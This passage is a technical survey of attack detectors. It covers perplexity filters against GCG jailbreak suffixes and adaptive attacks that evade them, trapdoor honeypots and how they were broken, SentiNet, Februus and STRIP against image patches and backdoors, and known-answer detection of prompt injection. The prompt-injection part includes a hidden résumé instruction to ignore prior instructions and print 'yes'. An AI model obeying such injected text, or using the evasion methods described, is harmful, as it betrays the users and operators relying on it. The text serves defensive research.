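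Alon and Kamfonas reduced these false alarms by training a small classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a whole request plus a suffix, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were only a few words. On test data, the classifier caught 355 GCG attacks and missed four. It scored 94.2% on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms and counts misses more heavily, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000. These figures imply only one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts. However, the test prompts came from the same seven sources as the training prompts, and Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would have been better.

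The same classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their scores on both measures overlapped with those of ordinary prompts, so no threshold would have separated them.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the filter on five chat models of about seven billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests with no attack attached, so the filter let all of those requests through and left the model to refuse them. They also tried a windowed version, which splits the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the whole prompt if any chunk is too improbable.

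Windows help because a long prompt can mask the high perplexity of a short suffix. Suppose that 200 ordinary tokens have an average probability of 0.1 and a 20-token suffix averages 0.0001. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole prompt's is only about 19. A ten-token window inside the suffix would still score 10,000. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual suspicious tokens.

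Both filters stopped nearly all standard GCG attacks, letting through at most 1% on any model. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. These rates depended heavily on the model used for scoring. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% of the instructions with ChatGLM and 16.2% with Guanaco. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, and the plain filter caught every attack with its average false positive rate, about one alarm in 630 would be real. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to discard so many ordinary queries, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

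They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter. The attacker minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

where the first term is small when the model starts to comply, the second is small when the suffix has low perplexity, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the attacks nearly always passed the plain filter. The windowed filter was harder to beat. Only 17% of attacks with a 20-token suffix passed it, and the attacks jailbroke the model 32% of the time. A ten-token suffix did better, with 32% passing the filter and a success rate of 52%. Even then, at most 32% of attempts could have both passed the filter and worked. With larger values of $\alpha$, the attack was no more effective than simply making the harmful request.

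For images, by contrast, informed attackers usually defeat a detector easily. Following a gradient is much harder in text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token with a different one. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. They claimed only that the filter had withstood the optimisers available at the time.

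### Fluent attacks in later tests

By 2024, attack designers had adjusted to perplexity filters. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks, because these filters are now an established defence. It also notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable. A threshold of 1,000 chosen for GPT-2 therefore has no particular meaning for another model.

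An experiment in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) suggests that perplexity filters can miss some automated attacks almost entirely. It used a language model to score 1,040 prompts from each of four automated methods, then removed the 20% of all 4,160 prompts with the highest perplexity. This removed 827 GCG prompts but only five from the other three methods combined. One of those three, AutoDAN, evolves a population of prompts by keeping the more successful ones and paraphrasing them. So GCG's jumbled text comes from its way of searching, not from automation alone. The experiment included no ordinary prompts, so it doesn't measure a false positive rate. It also doesn't show that the 213 remaining GCG prompts could evade a filter, since GCG supplied a quarter of the prompts and the cut could remove only a fifth.

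*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on six recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. It used 100 fluent jailbreaks, most of them from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records, one for each combination of prompt, model and threshold. The perplexity detector flagged none of them, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded. The filter also had a related rule based on token ratios, which filtered 803 records.

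Pratap and colleagues used a different filter from Alon and Kamfonas, but a better threshold would not have helped. They report that the jailbreaks had perplexities within or below the range of ordinary prompts, so a threshold low enough to catch them would have blocked most normal traffic. Nobody had designed these jailbreaks to evade this filter. The result agrees with the 23 misses in 2023, so old attacks or old models are unlikely to explain it.

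Indirect prompt injections, like jailbreaks, don't need strange text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes an attacker who emails a user instructions that make the user's assistant forward private messages. Such instructions can be as fluent as the other emails in the inbox.

### Planting a trapdoor

A perplexity filter works only if attackers happen to leave the sign it detects, which is text with high perplexity. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, tried to control which sign attackers would leave. Their method borrows the idea of a honeypot, a decoy computer that security teams expose so that intruders will attack it and reveal themselves.

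An attacker who wants an image classified as, say, a stop sign usually searches for a small perturbation that lowers the model's loss for that class. Shan and colleagues add an easy route to low loss to the model, so the search tends to follow it instead of finding one of the model's natural weaknesses. They create this route the same way an attacker plants a backdoor.

The defender first chooses a class $y_t$ to protect and stamps a pattern on randomly chosen training images. The formula is the same as for an adversarial patch, except that the mask $m$ is 0.1 inside the region instead of 1, which makes the pattern faint. For example, a pixel with value 100 becomes 115.5 where the pattern's value is 255. Shan and colleagues used a six-by-six-pixel square in the bottom right corner to protect a single class. To protect every class, they gave each one its own pattern of five small squares scattered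 across the image.

The defender then trains the model on both kinds of image. If $\Delta$ stands for the stamped pattern, training minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,L(f(x+\Delta), y_t)$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and the second trains it to assign any image with the pattern to class $y_t$. In the experiments, the model did this for at least 97% of test images with the pattern.

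Let $g(x)$ be the list of activations for an input $x$ just before the model computes its class probabilities. Next, the defender stamps the pattern on many images from other classes and averages $g(x)$ over the stamped images to get the trapdoor's signature, $S_\Delta$.

When a new input arrives and the model assigns it to class $y_t$, the detector compares its activations with the signature for that class, using cosine similarity:

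$$\cos\big(g(x), S_\Delta\big) = \frac{g(x)\cdot S_\Delta}{\|g(x)\|\,\|S_\Delta\|}$$

This measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. Suppose the signature is $(4, 1, 0)$. An input with activations $(8, 2, 0)$ has a similarity of 1, and one with activations $(0, 1, 4)$ has a similarity of about 0.06. The detector flags the input if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets by measuring clean images.

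### What trapdoors caught

Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, 43 kinds of road sign and the faces of 1,283 people. They used six attack methods, including projected gradient descent, the Carlini–Wagner attack and one that does not need gradients. With every class protected, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks for each combination of dataset and method at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 88.3% at a rate of 2%. The trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about one percentage point.

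They also checked that the trapdoor was responsible. Attacked images were clearly closer than clean images to the signature in a road-sign model with the trapdoor, but not in one without it.

With trapdoors, attacks that forced the model into a more confident mistake were, if anything, easier to catch. When Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0 to 50, the detection rate of a method based on local intrinsic dimensionality fell below 2%. The trapdoor detector's rate stayed between 97% and 100% across settings from 0 to 100. They argue that a search for high confidence is less likely to stop at a small natural weakness before it reaches the trapdoor.

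An attacker might try to remove the trapdoor first. Shan and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the full pattern, trained the trapdoor out of a copy of the model, and built attacks on the cleaned copy. These attacks no longer matched the signature, but at most 6.7% of them worked on the original model. Attacks built on a model that had never contained a trapdoor worked on the original at most 3% of the time. Attacks usually transfer between similar models, but planting the trapdoor had evidently changed the model enough to prevent most of them from doing so.

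Shan and colleagues also show mathematically that an attack is very likely to succeed if it produces activations close to those of the trapdoor. They acknowledge that they have not shown that a successful attack must produce such activations. The claim that attackers will fall into the trapdoor therefore depends on experiments, and on how hard the attackers in those experiments tried to avoid it.

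### Carlini's attack and the response

Shan and colleagues gave Carlini an early implementation before the final version of their paper appeared. He defeated the basic version in two and a half hours, as he reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020). His perturbations stayed within the original size limit, and the detector caught none of his attacks at a false positive rate of 10%. Its AUROC fell from a reported 0.97 or higher against earlier attacks to below 0.02, far worse than guessing.

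Carlini began with a standard adaptive attack that pushes the image towards a wrong class and its activations away from the signature. This alone brought the AUROC down to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried an attack with the same formula, and Carlini could not explain why theirs failed. He then improved the attack by working on one goal at a time. While the model still gave the right answer, he changed the image to cause an error, leaving out any part of the change that would make the image easier to detect. Once the model was wrong, he worked only on evading the detector.

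Carlini showed that an attacker who does not know the signature can estimate it by running ordinary attacks on many images and averaging the activations they produce. The estimate is good because ordinary attacks tend to fall into the trapdoor. The better the trapdoor works against unprepared attackers, the more easily a prepared attacker can discover the signature to avoid.

Shan and colleagues added both attacks to their paper and accepted that the attacks "effectively break" the basic trapdoor. They proposed a repair in which the detector compares only a small random sample of neurons and can keep changing the sample. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic detector and about 40% of the time when the detector used 5% of the neurons. Planting several trapdoors per class made little difference to that attacker's success.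 Combining several trapdoors with random sampling limited the success rate of an attacker who had to estimate the signature to just under 40%.

Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary. A success rate of 40% is still high for an attacker who can try again, and a different attack might do better. Carlini did not test the repaired version in his 2020 paper, but *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), which he co-wrote, reported evading a trapdoor detector with random sampling. Shan and colleagues confirmed the result.

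### Whether an attack needs to leave the indicator

High perplexity comes from the attacker's method. GCG produces high-perplexity text because its search doesn't account for fluency, so switching to AutoDAN, which keeps the text fluent, was enough to avoid the perplexity filter. The trapdoor signature comes from the model, which the defender has shaped so that many different searches end in the same place. Switching from one standard image attack to another therefore did not help the attacker. This is an advantage over perplexity filters and over detectors trained on examples of attacks.

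However, an attack can succeed without either indicator. A language model can comply with a harmful request written in plain English, so the attacker loses nothing by writing normally. An image classifier with a trapdoor can still make mistakes unrelated to the trapdoor, and Carlini found such mistakes without using a larger perturbation.

The two detectors differ most in what an attacker must do to avoid them. A person who copies a role-play prompt from a forum gets past a perplexity filter without knowing the filter exists. Evading a trapdoor takes some expertise, since the attacker has to suspect there is one, obtain or imitate the model, and change the attack's objective. Trapdoors could therefore stop many attackers who rely on standard software, even though they fail against an expert.

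A perplexity filter is also much easier to try than trapdoors, because an operator can run a small model such as GPT-2 in front of a chatbot without changing the chatbot. Trapdoors require control over training, and protecting every class took up to 50% more training time in Shan and colleagues' experiments. For an operator who mainly fears GCG-style suffixes, a perplexity filter that sends suspicious prompts to a second check may be worth using despite its false alarms. It offers almost no protection from fluent jailbreaks. Detecting those requires examining something other than how predictable the words are.

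## SentiNet: cutting out the influential region and trying it on clean images

A defender who uses a perplexity filter or a trapdoor has to decide in advance what trace an attack will leave. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) tried to avoid that decision with SentiNet, a detector based on a component test. It finds the part of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer, pastes it onto clean images, and counts how many then get the same answer. If nearly all do, the part is probably an attack.

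SentiNet is meant to detect small patches and triggers that work on many different images. In their tests, Chou and colleagues used the patch introduced in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which points out that an attacker could put such a patch online for others to download and print.

Chou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. They also allow that the attacker may have compromised the model by planting a backdoor during training or altering the weights afterwards. In that case, SentiNet uses the compromised model both to find the suspicious region and to test it.

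### Finding the region

Suppose the classifier assigns an image $x$ to class $y$. SentiNet first lists other classes the image might contain. An algorithm called selective search divides the image into many segments by following its edges and patterns, and the classifier labels each segment. SentiNet keeps the $k$ most confident labels other than $y$. Chou and colleagues recommend setting $k$ slightly above the number of classes in a typical image, so they used $k = 2$ for ImageNet, where each photograph contains about 1.5 classes.

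SentiNet then computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for $y$ and makes a mask from every part with at least 15% of the maximum intensity. Because this threshold is low, the mask often includes harmless parts of the image too. In one example from a face-recognition model, it covered both the trigger and the person's face.

SentiNet trims the mask for $y$ by making a Grad-CAM mask for each of the extra classes and subtracting it from the mask for $y$. In the face example, the face is also evidence for other identities, so the subtraction removes it and leaves the trigger. SentiNet tests the original mask as well as the trimmed ones, in case the subtraction removes too much.

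### The paste test and its noise control

Let $m$ be one of the masks, $t$ a clean test image, and $r$ an image of random noise. SentiNet makes two altered copies of $t$:

$$t_x = (1-m)\odot t + m\odot x \qquad\qquad t_r = (1-m)\odot t + m\odot r$$

The copy $t_x$ contains the suspicious region, and $t_r$ contains noise in the same place. SentiNet does this for $N$ test images, 100 in the experiments, and calculates two numbers:

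$$\text{Fooled} = \sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t_x)=y\big] \qquad\qquad \text{AvgConf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathrm{conf}(t_r)$$

Fooled is the number of test images that the classifier assigns to $y$ once they contain the region. AvgConf is the classifier's average confidence in its top class when the region contains only noise.

SentiNet needs the noise copies because a large object can change a classification just by covering up the original image. Suppose an adversarial patch covers 5% of an image, and pasting it onto 100 clean images makes the classifier label 94 of them "toaster". In another image, a harmless dog fills 60% of the frame. Pasting the dog onto the same 100 images makes the classifier label 90 of them "dog", since little else remains visible. The Fooled counts are almost equal, but the confidence scores on the noise copies differ. With noise in place of the patch, 95% of each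 test image is still visible, and the classifier's average confidence might be 0.88. With noise in place of the dog, only 40% is visible, and the average confidence might fall to 0.25. Only the patch scores high on both measures, which means it changes the classification without hiding much of the image.

A small harmless object would have a low Fooled count and a high AvgConf. Clean inputs therefore tend to be high on only one of the two measures, while attacks tend to be high on both. SentiNet plots both measures for a set of clean inputs, divides the horizontal axis into intervals, and fits a curve to the highest points in each interval. It classifies a new input as an attack if the input lies too far outside this curve. It sets the permitted distance using the clean inputs that fall outside the curve.

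### What SentiNet caught

Chou and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had published. The face-recognition model contained a trojan, a backdoor that an attacker adds by altering the weights of a finished model so that selected neurons respond strongly to a trigger. The road-sign model had learned from poisoned training data to classify a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which they attacked with the toaster patch. They counted only attacks that fooled the model. In the ImageNet test, the patch worked on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of those.

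| Model | Attack | Attacks caught | Clean inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Trojan trigger (control: random noise) | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Face recognition | Trojan trigger (control: checkerboard) | 99.2% | 0.5% |
| Road signs | Backdoor, yellow flower | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet | One adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet | Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
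| ImageNet | Printed patch, on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The paper reports an average true positive rate of 96.22% and an average true negative rate, the share of clean inputs correctly passed, of 95.36%. These averages cover the first five rows, which leave out the printed patch, the most realistic of the six tests, and count the trojan twice because Chou and colleagues ran it with two control patterns. Including the printed patch would lower the averages slightly, to about 95.8% and 94.5%.

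The false positive rates are a bigger problem. In the single-patch test on ImageNet, SentiNet wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean images. If one image in 10,000 contained a patch, only about one alarm in 490 would be real.

For the video test, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it, in various positions. The unprotected classifier was right on all 610 clean frames and wrong on all 541 frames with the patch. SentiNet made errors in both groups, but a majority vote over every ten frames removed all of them. This is encouraging for systems that process video, although neighbouring frames are so alike that the test provides little evidence about other objects and settings.

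SentiNet did worst on road signs, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues think a coarse heatmap was probably the cause. In the road-sign network, the layer Grad-CAM uses has a 12-by-12 grid, compared with 16 by 16 in the face-recognition network. Larger cells make it harder to separate the flower from the rest of the sign, so the mask includes unrelated features, which alter both Fooled and AvgConf. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it with a finer grid. The close cropping of the images may also have contributed, because any region cut from a clean image probably contained a good part of a stop sign.

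The ImageNet patches covered about 25% of each image, which is large for this kind of attack. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) re-tested SentiNet on ImageNet with patches covering 5% to 7%. SentiNet caught 73.04% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.66% of clean images. Patch size may not explain the whole drop from 98.5%, because Chen and colleagues used a different classifier and were comparing SentiNet with their own detector. Still, the result suggests that SentiNet does less well on the small patches it is supposed to catch.

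### Attacks on the heatmap

If Grad-CAM does not highlight the patch, SentiNet has nothing useful to paste. Grad-CAM is also easy to attack in principle, because an attacker can compute how each pixel affects the heatmap. Chou and colleagues showed that noise spread over a whole image could reproduce a chosen heatmap almost exactly. They did not count this as a successful attack because, in their threat model, the attacker controls only a small region.

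They then restricted the noise to such a region and tried to move the heatmap elsewhere. When the noise was in the top left corner and the target was in the bottom right, the heatmap stayed close to the noise. Misdirecting SentiNet with a patch therefore looked infeasible.

Shrinking the heatmap worked better. Chou and colleagues took a working patch and gradually altered it until Grad-CAM no longer highlighted it, but the patch became less effective as the heatmap shrank. To see whether a patch could do both jobs, they optimised new ones for a combination of the two aims:

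$$\alpha\,L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{heatmap}}$$

The first term is small when the classifier outputs the attacker's class, and the second is small when the heatmap is faint. For each value of $\alpha$, they made 40 patches and tried each patch on 100 images. They counted a patch as hidden if the heatmap region covered less than half of it. At the best value of $\alpha$, the patches both fooled the classifier and stayed hidden about 10% of the time.

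Chou and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that an effective patch is bound to be conspicuous to Grad-CAM. The 10% is an average over patches, and an attacker would make many, test them privately and use the best. A better optimiser might also find better patches, as Carlini did with trapdoors. *IAP* (2025) later reported nearly invisible patches against ordinary classifiers that usually did not contain the point Grad-CAM rated most important, which suggests that this is possible. But hiding half of a patch does not guarantee evasion, because the visible half might still fool the classifier on enough test images to raise an alarm. Chou and colleagues did not measure how often their 10% would have passed the whole detector.

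The researchers examined the other steps mainly by argument. An attacker could design one part of a patch to resemble another class, so that SentiNet subtracts that part from the mask, but they thought such a patch would be very hard to make. They also doubted that an attacker who controls only a small region could steer selective search across the rest of the image. An attacker who trained the model could defeat the noise control by having trained it to respond to the noise. A defender can reduce this risk by choosing the pattern after receiving the model and checking that the model responds weakly to it. In the face-recognition test, random noise and a checkerboard gave nearly the same results.

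The heatmap experiments all used the ordinary ImageNet classifier. This is a serious gap because the threat model also includes poisoned and trojaned models. An attacker who makes only a patch can't change the model that produces the heatmaps, but a dishonest supplier can influence the heatmaps during training, as later attackers did. The supplier may therefore not have to weaken the attack to make the heatmap fainter.

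### What SentiNet misses

SentiNet works best when the attack is much more influential than its size would suggest. As the attack gets larger, AvgConf falls and the attack looks more like the harmless dog in the earlier example. Chou and colleagues found that semi-transparent patches covering more than about 35% of the image could drop below the detection boundary and still succeed 90% of the time. They also note that a large enough photograph of a real toaster would make the classifier output "toaster", so it is unclear what counts as an attack at that size.

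SentiNet probably also misses patches made for one particular image. It treats a region as harmless if pasting it onto other images doesn't affect how the model classifies them, so a patch that works only on its intended image should pass. A patch that works on any image is useful to someone who distributes patches to strangers, but an attacker who wants a camera to misread one particular road sign doesn't need one. That attacker's patch would still have to work from different angles and in different light.

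Attacks made of scattered pieces could also be hard for SentiNet to detect. In the two-patch test, it located both patches 97.4% of the time, but each was a complete toaster patch. Chou and colleagues did not test pieces that work only in combination, though they suggest a more precise explanation method might help with them.

The detector is also slow. Chou and colleagues estimated a delay of about 2.5 seconds per image on a Tesla K80, a graphics processor from 2014. Selective search took about 2 seconds and Grad-CAM took 0.4. They assumed only 0.1 seconds for classifying the pasted images. Their own software took 2.5 seconds for that step, but they expected a more efficient version to be much faster. They considered the total delay acceptable for face recognition but probably too long for a self-driving car. Neural networks can segment an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, but Chou and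 colleagues rejected them because an attacker can control the segments they produce.

### Februus: repainting the region

Flagging a suspicious image is not always enough, because a car that refuses to classify a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore keeps SentiNet's use of Grad-CAM but replaces the paste test with a repair. It cuts the most influential region out of every incoming image, paints in a plausible replacement, and classifies the result, without trying to determine whether the region was an attack.

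The defender sets the size of the cut in advance, using clean images. Doan and colleagues removed as much as they could while keeping the loss of accuracy below two percentage points. Covering the region with a grey box could reduce accuracy by up to 10%, so they trained a generative adversarial network to fill the gap. In this case, one network fills the missing region and two others classify images as real or repainted, one using the whole picture and the other using the repainted part. The first network is trained to produce images that the other two classify as real. This training can use unlabelled images with randomly placed holes, so it needs no examples of triggers.

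In tests on small photographs, faces and two sets of road signs, Februus reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 100% to at most 0.25%. It lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points in every test. When the trigger covered 25% of a road-sign image, only 1.93% of attacks still worked, but accuracy on the repaired images fell to about 81% because too little of the original was left to guide the repainting. Februus added between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image on a newer graphics card. Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the face-recognition task, far above the 2.5 seconds that Chou and colleagues had estimated.

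Februus has no paste test, so it does not depend on the attack working on other images, and in principle it could remove a patch made for a single photograph. But it depends even more heavily on Grad-CAM, because a trigger outside the cut region reaches the classifier unchanged.

Doan and colleagues did test a dishonest supplier. They trained a backdoored road-sign model with an extra penalty on the heatmap of any image containing the trigger. A weak penalty had little effect on Februus. A strong one made the heatmap misleading, but it also reduced the model's accuracy, the backdoor's success, and the model's average confidence, which fell below 20%. A buyer would probably notice that something was wrong with such a model. Doan and colleagues took this as evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, but the result depends on how well the defenders designed the attack on their own system, as does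 the 10% result for SentiNet.

### STRIP: blending the whole input

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the entire incoming image with each of $N$ clean images, without using a heatmap, and measures the classifier's confidence on the mixtures. A blend of two ordinary photographs is usually ambiguous. But a strong trigger still works when another picture shows through it, so the classifier keeps predicting the attacker's class with high confidence.

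Gao and colleagues trained a digit classifier to answer 7 whenever a small square appeared in the corner. When they blended a clean image of an 8 with images of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the classifier's answers varied. When they added the square to the 8 and repeated the blends, it answered 7 every time.

STRIP measures certainty with entropy. If $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th mixture, and there are $M$ classes, the score is

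$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

A mixture with probabilities of 0.5 for each of two classes contributes an entropy of 1, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 contributes about 0.08. STRIP flags the input if the average entropy is too low. The formula measures the classifier's uncertainty about each mixture rather than disagreement between mixtures, so a classifier that confidently answered 3 for one mixture and 5 for the next would also have low entropy. In practice, clean mixtures were ambiguous enough for the method to work.

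The defender computes the entropy of many clean images, fits a normal distribution, and sets a threshold such as the lowest 1%. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the square trigger and no attacks in four other tests with other triggers, on images including small photographs and road signs. Ten mixtures were enough on road signs, and checking an image took about 6 milliseconds.

STRIP can catch large triggers that defeat SentiNet because it never cuts anything out. Gao and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture as a trigger, spread over the whole image at 70% transparency. SentiNet would have had to cut out nearly the whole image, and the noise control would then have made the attack look harmless. STRIP separated all the attacked images from the clean ones.

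But blending works only if the trigger is effective on almost any image. An attacker can train a backdoor that responds to the trigger only on images of certain classes, such as animals but not ships. Blending in another image may then disable the trigger. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against such triggers and say that SentiNet isn't either. Februus did better against a backdoor of this kind in face recognition, reducing its success rate from about 98% to 15%.

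An attacker who controls training can also target the entropy directly. Gao and colleagues added blended images with the trigger to the training data and gave them random labels. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time on unblended images, and attacked and clean inputs now had similar entropies. However, the entropies of clean images had become unusually high, so a careful defender would have noticed that something was wrong with the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) then removed this warning sign by keeping the entropies of both kinds of input close to their values before the attack, with a small loss of accuracy.

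### Later detectors

Jujutsu, the detector that Chen and colleagues compared with SentiNet, is similar to it but handles large harmless objects differently. It pastes the suspicious region into the least influential part of a clean image, where the region is unlikely to cover the main object, so a noise control is less necessary. Jujutsu uses only two test images instead of 100 and raises an alarm if both get the same label as the original input.

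A small bird that fits inside the region can still cause a false alarm, so Jujutsu adds a check similar to Februus. It repaints the suspicious region in the original image and withdraws the alarm if the label stays the same, since repainting should not change the label of a harmless image. Across four sets of images, the paste test alone caught about 96% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3.3%. Repainting the whole region reduced the false positive rate to 0.71% and left the detection rate almost unchanged. With both checks, a false alarm requires the region to change the label of other images and to be essential to the label of its own.

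Most recent work on patches no longer tries regions on clean data. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes locating a patch and then masking or repainting it as a prevailing approach. *SpaNN* (2025) still starts from a saliency map, but it applies many thresholds where SentiNet used only 15%, and looks for patterns in how the highlighted areas change. Its accuracy on image classification was at least 96.64%, however many patches an image contained. *DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and replaces the areas it identifies as adversarial with the new version. Unlike SentiNet, these designs don't depend on a patch working across different images, but they also give up SentiNet's most direct evidence, which is showing that the region can control the model's predictions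 on other images.

Component tests are still used against backdoors. *DetectViT* (2026), which examines a model's internal attention weights, compares its results with those of five other detectors. Three of them work somewhat like STRIP, by checking how the model's predictions change when the input is transformed.

The recent method most similar to SentiNet is TRACE, from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025). Object detection models find and label several objects in one scene, so a trigger might affect only one of them. According to *AutoDetect* (2025), TRACE varies the background of an image and checks whether the model still detects the same objects. Images containing a trigger give much more consistent results than clean ones. TRACE also varies the objects in the foreground, and in that test clean images give the more consistent results.

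## Known-answer tests for instructions hidden in text

Known-answer detection applies an idea similar to SentiNet's paste test to language models. The defender places a suspicious text beside a simple task with a known answer, and flags the text if the model fails the task. The method targets indirect prompt injections, which replace the user's task with one the attacker chose.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hiring manager who screens résumés with a language model. The manager asks whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with a certain programming tool, and the software adds the text of the résumé. An unqualified applicant has included a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and print "yes". If the line is in white letters on a white background, the manager can't see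 it, but the model still reads it. The manager's question is the target task, and the applicant's instruction is the injected task.

A filter could instead look for wording typical of injections. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern-based detection catches 95% to 100% of injections that openly override earlier instructions or try to extract data, but only 35% to 45% of subtle ones without such keywords. Filters can also block harmless text. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a translation tool with an injection filter could not translate a blog post about prompt injection.

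### Repeating a secret key

Yohei Nakajima suggested known-answer detection in a 2022 post on Twitter. The defender first draws a random string, called the secret key, and writes an instruction telling a language model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. The defender then adds the suspicious text, runs the model, and checks whether the key appears in the output. Let $k$ be the key, $s(k)$ the instruction, $x$ the suspicious text and $g$ the detecting model. If $\|$ means joining two texts, the detector flags $x$ when

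$$k \notin g\big(s(k)\,\|\,x\big)$$

Suppose the key is DGDSGNH and the text is a sentence from a film review. The sentence contains no instruction, so the model outputs DGDSGNH and the text passes. In a hostile version, the same sentence comes before an instruction to label a second review as positive or negative. The model outputs "negative", and the detector flags the text because the key is missing. The added instruction is harmless in itself, but the output shows that something in the text can override the defender's instruction.

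The key is random so that an attacker can't write it into the text in advance. A key of seven capital letters has about 8 billion possible values. The defender needs no examples of attacks, and each check takes only one run of the model.

### The 2023 benchmark

Liu and colleagues compared five defences meant to keep the model on the target task with five meant to detect the injection. *PIArena* (2026) still divides defences into prevention and detection. Liu and colleagues' benchmark used seven tasks: spotting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, deciding whether one statement follows from another, judging sentiment, detecting spam, and summarising. Each served as both target and injected task, giving 49 combinations.

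The table shows the range of results across the seven target tasks. The attack combined line breaks, a false claim that the task was complete, and an order to ignore earlier instructions. The perplexity filters used Llama 2, because GPT-4 did not provide the token probabilities they need. The other detectors used GPT-4.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 77–100% | 0–3% |
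| Perplexity of short windows | 40–99% | 0–4% |
| Asking the model whether to allow the text | 0% | 15–93% |
| Checking whether the reply suits the target task | 15–100% | 0–13% |
| Known-answer detection | 0–12% | 0–7% |

Known-answer detection had the best balance of errors. The perplexity filters did badly because injected instructions, like human-written jailbreaks, can be fluent.

Simpler attacks were sometimes much harder to detect. When the target task was grammar correction and the injected task was sentiment analysis, known-answer detection missed 53% of attacks that only appended the injected task. It missed 76% of those that added an order to ignore earlier instructions, and 86% of those that added a false claim that the target task was complete. GPT-4 performed the injected task correctly on 75% to 92% of the texts that passed the check.

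These texts could divert GPT-4 from correcting grammar but not from repeating the key. Known-answer detection measures a text's effect on a substitute task, which may differ from its effect on the user's task.

### Training a model to be easily diverted

If a model resists injected instructions, it will keep repeating the key, and the detector will miss the attack. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injection. Used as detectors, these models missed 99% and 95% of attacks designed to evade them. About one in twenty of the missed attacks still made the same model perform the injected task when it was working for the user.

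DataSentinel therefore trains the detecting model to be *more* vulnerable to injection, while a simulated attacker tries to evade it. For one clean text $x$ and one injected task, the training objective is

$$\min_g\Big[\max_{x'}\Big(-\ell\big(k, g(s(k)\,\|\,x')\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(y', f(t\,\|\,x')\big)\Big)+\beta\,\ell\big(k, g(s(k)\,\|\,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ is the text with an injection, $f$ is the protected model, $t$ is the user's instruction, and $y'$ is the reply the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model is likely to produce the stated output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The simulated attacker looks for an $x'$ that makes the detecting model repeat the key and makes the protected model output $y'$. Training then changes the detecting model so that it fails to repeat the key for $x'$ but still repeats it for $x$.

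Liu and colleagues approximated the solution by alternating between improving the attack and training the detecting model for three rounds. In each round, they used GCG's search method to adjust a string placed before the injected task, then updated the detecting model with ordinary training. The simulated attacker knew the key, which a real attacker would not. Training used 500 summarisation tasks built from news text and took about three hours on one graphics card.

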